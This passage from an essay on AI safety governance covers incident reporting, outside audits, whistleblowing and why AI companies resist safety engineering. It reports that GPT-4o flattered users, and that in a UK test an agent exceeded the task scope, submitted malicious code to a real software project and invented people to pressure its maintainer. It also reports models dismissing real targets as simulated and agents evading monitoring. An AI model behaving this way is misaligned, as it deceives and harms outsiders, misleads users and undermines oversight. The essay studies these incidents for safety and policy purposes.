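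Britain has no general AI law of this kind. That September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting rules applied to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026). A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, planned to ask companies whether they would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control may be failing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Such a duty would cover many near misses that the American and European laws leave out.

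### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

A warning can reach the right people and still have no effect, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The update flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI published an account of the decision the following week. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's researchers had discussed flattery as a risk, but the company had no release test for it. Managers weighed the testers' vague unease against the good results and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

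The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. It then judged the result by other users' approval. People who enjoy flattery can reward it in both training and a trial, so both could fail for the same reason.

The testers could reach the people making the decision, but nobody had settled how much a hunch should count when it conflicted with the measurements. OpenAI later said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if the test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates first.

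### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving a research system where AI agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although the agent had abused the project's code review process.

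AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. To measure what the models could do, AISI had switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks. It had also made several assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

| Assumption | What happened |
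|---|---|
| Agents would use the internet to download tools | Some used it to target real people |
| Models trained to behave well did not need a specific ban on this | AISI gave no such ban, and the training did not prevent it |
| The agents knew they could solve the task inside the simulation | In some runs, an error in the instructions suggested that they could not |
| General security monitoring was enough | It raised the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July |

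The error in the instructions cannot explain all of the agent's misbehavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, told GitHub, which hosts the project, and published its findings on 4 August. None of the laws in the table would clearly have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the agent had deceived a stranger instead of its developer. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research calls the experiment reasonable and the disclosure right, but says AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. "You just don't test without monitoring," says Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National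 Cyber Security Centre.

It was less clear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, invalidly, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

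Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is only in a simulation. A tester who accepts that claim could dismiss a real warning, and so could a monitor reading the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's investigation. It mentions that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI now requires staff to justify any such access and is adding checks that the agents can solve each task by the intended route.

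Other testers could learn a lot from these investigations, but AISI was examining its own test and Anthropic its own model. In August, AISI said it also intended to have METR carry out an independent review. METR had already published a proposal, on the day of the alarm, for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. METR says the proposal covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

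### How an outside audit could work

Investigators can see only what a company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits in which independent experts check a developer's claims against private information. The auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its model weights and how it makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power and records of the company's decisions.

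The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more private information and make them less reliant on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would affect their findings. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

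To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read highly sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarize material too sensitive even for that. The public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire when they change, since a new model can make an audit out of date within days.

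The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would audit the auditors. These precautions matter because many people who would work as auditors helped write the proposal, including staff from METR and Apollo Research.

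### A review without most of its best evidence

METR's latest work at Anthropic is a good test of such an arrangement. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

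METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, a combined score from many tests, METR put the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent.

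These ranges matter because Anthropic's research threshold refers to a doubling of the pace of progress. The test scores alone cannot show whether the pace has doubled, so a reader would want to see the other evidence. But METR's reviewers explain in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

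The review was still useful. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also compare Anthropic's public and private writing, which no outsider could have done without access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the August risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

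The main harm from the redactions is that readers cannot check METR's judgement where it mattered most, and can only decide how much to trust it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another team might have read the same material and settled on 1.4 or 2.5.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the report did not justify withholding it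 from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the evidence shows how to automate AI research, publishing it could cause the acceleration that worries METR. Byrne is right that this doesn't rule out sharing it confidentially, although a committee of politicians would need technical help to interpret it. A second group of specialists, working under the same rules as METR, could check the judgement without giving anything to competitors.

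### Warnings from inside

Employees may know things that a company would not think to show an auditor. In 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers described in the letter involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

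California's SB 53 protects employees who tell their managers or the authorities that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and pass reports to directors every quarter. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's more general laws.

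In the EU, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential online reporting form. In October 2026, people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns gave public evidence to Britain's Parliament, and MPs immediately put it to representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The warnings got an answer within hours, but the hearing did less to help people who want to report a problem and keep their jobs.

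### Objections from the people affected

Pilots, auditors and employees mostly report that a system is failing to do what its designers wanted, but some people object to the designers' goal itself. For example, the hospital's agent could pass every test by correctly identifying two files as one patient's and merging them, even though she had asked a clinic to keep her psychiatric notes separate.

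*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that developers cannot settle such cases with better mathematics, because people have not agreed on what "safe" should mean for the system. Drawing on cybernetics, the paper proposes that developers build feedback channels for everyone the system affects. Developers would make commitments to those people about how the system should work, and the people could dispute both the results and the commitments. The paper treats dissent as a special form of feedback because it challenges the system's existing goal, whereas an ordinary rating helps the system meet that goal.

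The GPT-4o update shows why a developer needs both. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to learn how to please users, but it took public complaints to show that the model pleased them too much. Those complaints worked because millions of people could see the problem and OpenAI could reverse it. But the hospital's patient may never learn that an agent merged her files. If she does, she needs to reach someone who can separate them and change the rule for other patients. A form sent to the software supplier's help desk would probably accomplish neither.

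Channels for dissent also have drawbacks. People disagree, the best organised may drown out the rest, and a developer who waits for consensus may never get it. It is also hard to know in advance whom to ask. The maintainers of the software project that Mythos 5 attacked were not AISI's users or Anthropic's customers, and had never agreed to take part in a test. AISI and GitHub told them afterwards.

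## Why do AI organisations resist designing for failure?

Complaints and warnings change little if an organisation has strong reasons to carry on. Kroll and colleagues looked for those reasons in past disasters, from Chernobyl to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They identified six "unlearned lessons" and think AI companies are ignoring all of them.

### Six unlearned lessons

| Lesson | How Kroll and colleagues think it shows in AI |
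|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Developers treat good scores on tests for bias or toxicity as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Managers reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
| Permanent rush | Companies talk of an "AI race", and customers come to depend on unfinished products |
| No bad news | Companies sideline research on harms or route it through lawyers and publicists |
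| Trust in safe components | Companies rely on filters and well-behaved models without examining the whole system |
| Passing on responsibility | A "human in the loop" takes the blame, and the supplier disclaims any harm |

The right-hand column is mostly assertion. The examples behind it vary a lot in strength.

The best example concerns risk perception. An American health-care program chose patients for extra help by predicting how much their care would cost. Black patients tend to have lower medical spending than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much help they needed. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that cost was a biased measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 and estimated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from about 18 to 47 per cent. They measured this failure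 in a system already in use, though one case cannot establish how common such oversights are.

The Uber crash in Tempe is good evidence for the lesson about responsibility. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, although the company had built a system that depended on her attention. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

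The evidence that organisations resist bad news is mixed. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified in 2021 that the company had ignored its own research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls. Meta disputed her reading of the research, but she provided internal documents. Kroll and colleagues also mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", though this is weak evidence. Their clearest case is Silicon Valley Bank, which ran a test that showed it was vulnerable to rising interest rates. Its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

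Engineers have known for decades that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, but the examples here, CrowdStrike's outage and a cracked part in a space shuttle, did not involve AI.

The evidence is weakest for incentives and rush, even though these would best explain why a company that knows about a danger carries on anyway. Kroll and colleagues cite Boeing for incentives, and Chernobyl and the USS *Scorpion* for rush, but they offer almost nothing from inside an AI company for either. The *Scorpion* was a submarine that sank in 1968 after the Navy had cut short its overhaul, and investigators never settled why it sank.

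### What people in the industry report

Kroll and colleagues say that studies of AI practitioners broadly confirm their list. Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners, who reported that their organisations' structures and incentives hindered responsible work. Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 and surveyed 267 more. Many wanted to fix problems at stages that the available techniques did not cover, such as data collection. Other studies found that practitioners struggled to use internal checklists and to connect controls on a model with dangers in the wider system.

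These studies are a useful but imperfect test. They mostly concern fairness and ethics, several predate ChatGPT, and Smart co-wrote one of them. A practitioner who cannot get time to check a hiring tool for bias may work under quite different pressures from someone deciding whether to release a frontier model.

Outside ratings also rely on limited evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded seven companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of human-level or more capable AI. The graders relied largely on published documents and a questionnaire, so a company could improve its grade by disclosing more. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of AI have this limitation, and that AI companies face less rigorous scrutiny than food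 suppliers do.

### The resignations of September and October 2026

Two resignations provide more recent evidence. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure, but not fake. He said researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

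*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two Anthropic managers who, unusually, publicly backed much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

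This supports the lessons about incentives and rush. Anthropic's own managers described the danger in public, which counts against the idea that the company fails to see the risks or hides bad news. An organisation can apparently know about a danger, discuss it openly and still carry on.

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken and that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his view that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as systems became more capable. He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be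 Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*).

OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That does not really answer the criticism, because Robinson objected to strengthening safeguards after each failure. OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure, and too little is public to treat them as evidence that the company suppresses bad news.

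People who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical employees, but the worry about pace extends well beyond the two who resigned. More than 1,300 people at frontier developers had signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

Besides making statements about safety, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the summer's incidents. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. If so, Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue for safety. OpenAI, meanwhile, told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

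### Two companies and one safety step

Coxon and Marks both describe a trap that companies can fall into without being reckless. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each can either take a safety step, such as two more months of testing, or skip it. The table shows invented profits.

| | B takes the step | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the step** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 3, B earns 8 |
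| **A skips it** | A earns 8, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B takes the step, A earns 8 by skipping it and 6 by taking it. If B skips it, A earns 4 by skipping it and 3 by taking it. Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping the step, and the same is true for B. So both skip it and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by taking it. These figures don't include any harm to the public.

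Trust does not solve this, because A gains by skipping the step even when it is certain that B will take it. A regulator can solve it with a penalty. If it fines each company 3 for skipping, A earns 5 by skipping against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, so taking the step becomes the better choice in both cases.

But the result depends on the payoffs. Suppose customers dislike the less careful product, so that a company that skips the step while its rival takes it earns 5 instead of 8. Each company then does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to take the step, A should take it too. In this version, public promises and credible inspections might be enough to get both companies to take the step without a fine.

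Anthropic's "race to the top" is a bet on something like the second version, in which careful companies draw others along. There is a little evidence for it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match a commitment Anthropic had made about outside evaluators. But a company gives up much less by matching that commitment than by matching a long delay, so his statement is weak evidence of what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

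### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

The obvious solution to the problem in the first table is for both companies to agree to take the step. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from this law, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

Both statements soon became evidence in a lawsuit. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* draws on the companies' public statements.

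A company may normally slow down by itself, and even copy a rival that does so, but the law forbids rivals from agreeing to slow down. Altman's offer to match Anthropic could therefore look like competing on safety or like accepting an invitation to make such an agreement, depending on who describes it.

Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had stopped its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that want to delay a product together therefore have some reason to ask for an antitrust exemption first.

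According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration objected that the leading companies would use it to protect themselves from competitors. That worry is fair, because companies that are already ahead could benefit from an agreed pace, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safety delay from an ordinary cartel. An American waiver would also leave European competition law in place, and Constantin points out that the companies have nobody to ask for an equivalent there.

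Companies can cooperate in many useful ways without agreeing on a pace for releases. They can share reports of near misses, or a method for detecting a dangerous fault, and still release what they like. A joint promise to delay, which is the kind of agreement that would change the first table, carries the greatest legal risk.

A law that binds every company would avoid the problem, because each would be obeying the government instead of a rival. Amodei asked Congress for such rules again around the start of December. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine *National Review*, that Amodei's proposals have met an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

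### Better reasons to resist

Some of the resistance is technical, because engineers have good grounds to doubt that methods built for fully specified systems will work on learned ones. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional process in eight steps, from describing a system's surroundings to writing its safety case. Most of these steps are hard to carry out for a general-purpose model, whose uses are unpredictable and whose workings are poorly understood. Bloomfield and Rushby think critical systems need different methods, not just more effort, so more of the usual testing will not be enough.

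They do suggest a partial solution. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by monitoring a few outside measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything in the core. A hospital could treat its records agent similarly, by limiting how many records the agent changes in an hour and checking that staff can restore them. But it is hard to identify equivalent measurements for an agent that can write and run any program.

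Another worry is that analysis turns into paperwork, as the York researchers found with some safety cases. Kroll and colleagues share this worry and borrow the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals". They note that there are many competing standards for documenting datasets and models, but little research on whether the documents make anything safer. A company can guard against this by checking which designs or launches each document changed. If a document has changed none for several years, the sceptics are probably right about it.

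Delay also does harm. Suppose holding back a medical model for three months leads to 100 deaths it would have prevented. The delay is still worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an accident that would kill a million people by more than 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk from an AI model, so two people who care equally about safety can reach opposite conclusions.

Companies sometimes try to counter their own optimism by appointing a critic, but this may achieve little. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared people who disagreed with their group with people playing devil's advocate. Kroll and colleagues cite this work as evidence that dissent has limited effects when it is not authentic, or when others see it as a procedure. The experiment used small groups, so its findings may not apply to a company deciding on a launch. Even sincere dissent can fail when managers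 have the power to overrule it, as they did with the engineers who objected to launching *Challenger*.

Kroll and colleagues think it matters more whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. Their example is the *error budget* that reliability engineers use at large technology companies. A service that promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up that allowance, the team delays new features. Managers can often override the rule, but the engineers deliberately make this awkward.

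This works partly because outages hurt the company that causes them. It also assumes that some failure is acceptable, which makes no sense for a catastrophe. A company could apply the same idea to near misses, for example by deciding in advance that if one agent escapes from a test, all similar tests will stop until someone outside the team has found out why.

### How far does safety engineering transfer to AI?

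Kroll and colleagues treat an AI system as software together with the people and companies that build, sell and use it. They think it is wrong to assume that AI is so new that safety must be reinvented. Engineers keep large online services running even though these are also complex and constantly changing. Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems, which they think distracts from harms that already fall mainly on marginalised people.

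Hubinger and Marks, like Yudkowsky and Soares, worry that an AI component may pursue its own aims, a problem that reactor and aircraft designers did not face. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He cited the summer's break-ins by AI agents as evidence.

The worry extends beyond a few companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording affected the answers. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it is a poor measure of how large the danger is.

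The break-in at Hugging Face supports both views. The agents did something nobody had asked for, which is what Marks fears. But OpenAI's monitoring system was not running, which is the kind of failure Kroll and colleagues would look for.

Kroll and colleagues' approach also has a gap. They accept Leveson's argument that extra controls make a system safer when engineers derive them from an explicit model of that system and keep checking them against it. Engineers can draw such a model of a company and its software, but nobody has one for the inside of a frontier AI model. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's methods need changes for systems that learn from examples. Their refusal to discuss hypothetical inventions also fits badly with hazard analysis, which exists to consider accidents that have not happened yet. An analyst can add "the agent hides its actions from the monitor"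 to a diagram without taking a view on human extinction.

Alignment research has the opposite weakness, because most of it focuses on the model. The health-care program worked as its developers specified, so following their instructions more closely would not have made it treat Black patients any better. Kroll and colleagues also point out that more accurate facial recognition can make harmful surveillance more effective. Even with a perfect method for aligning models, someone would still have to decide what to align them with, who may stop a launch, and who checks that the monitoring is switched on.
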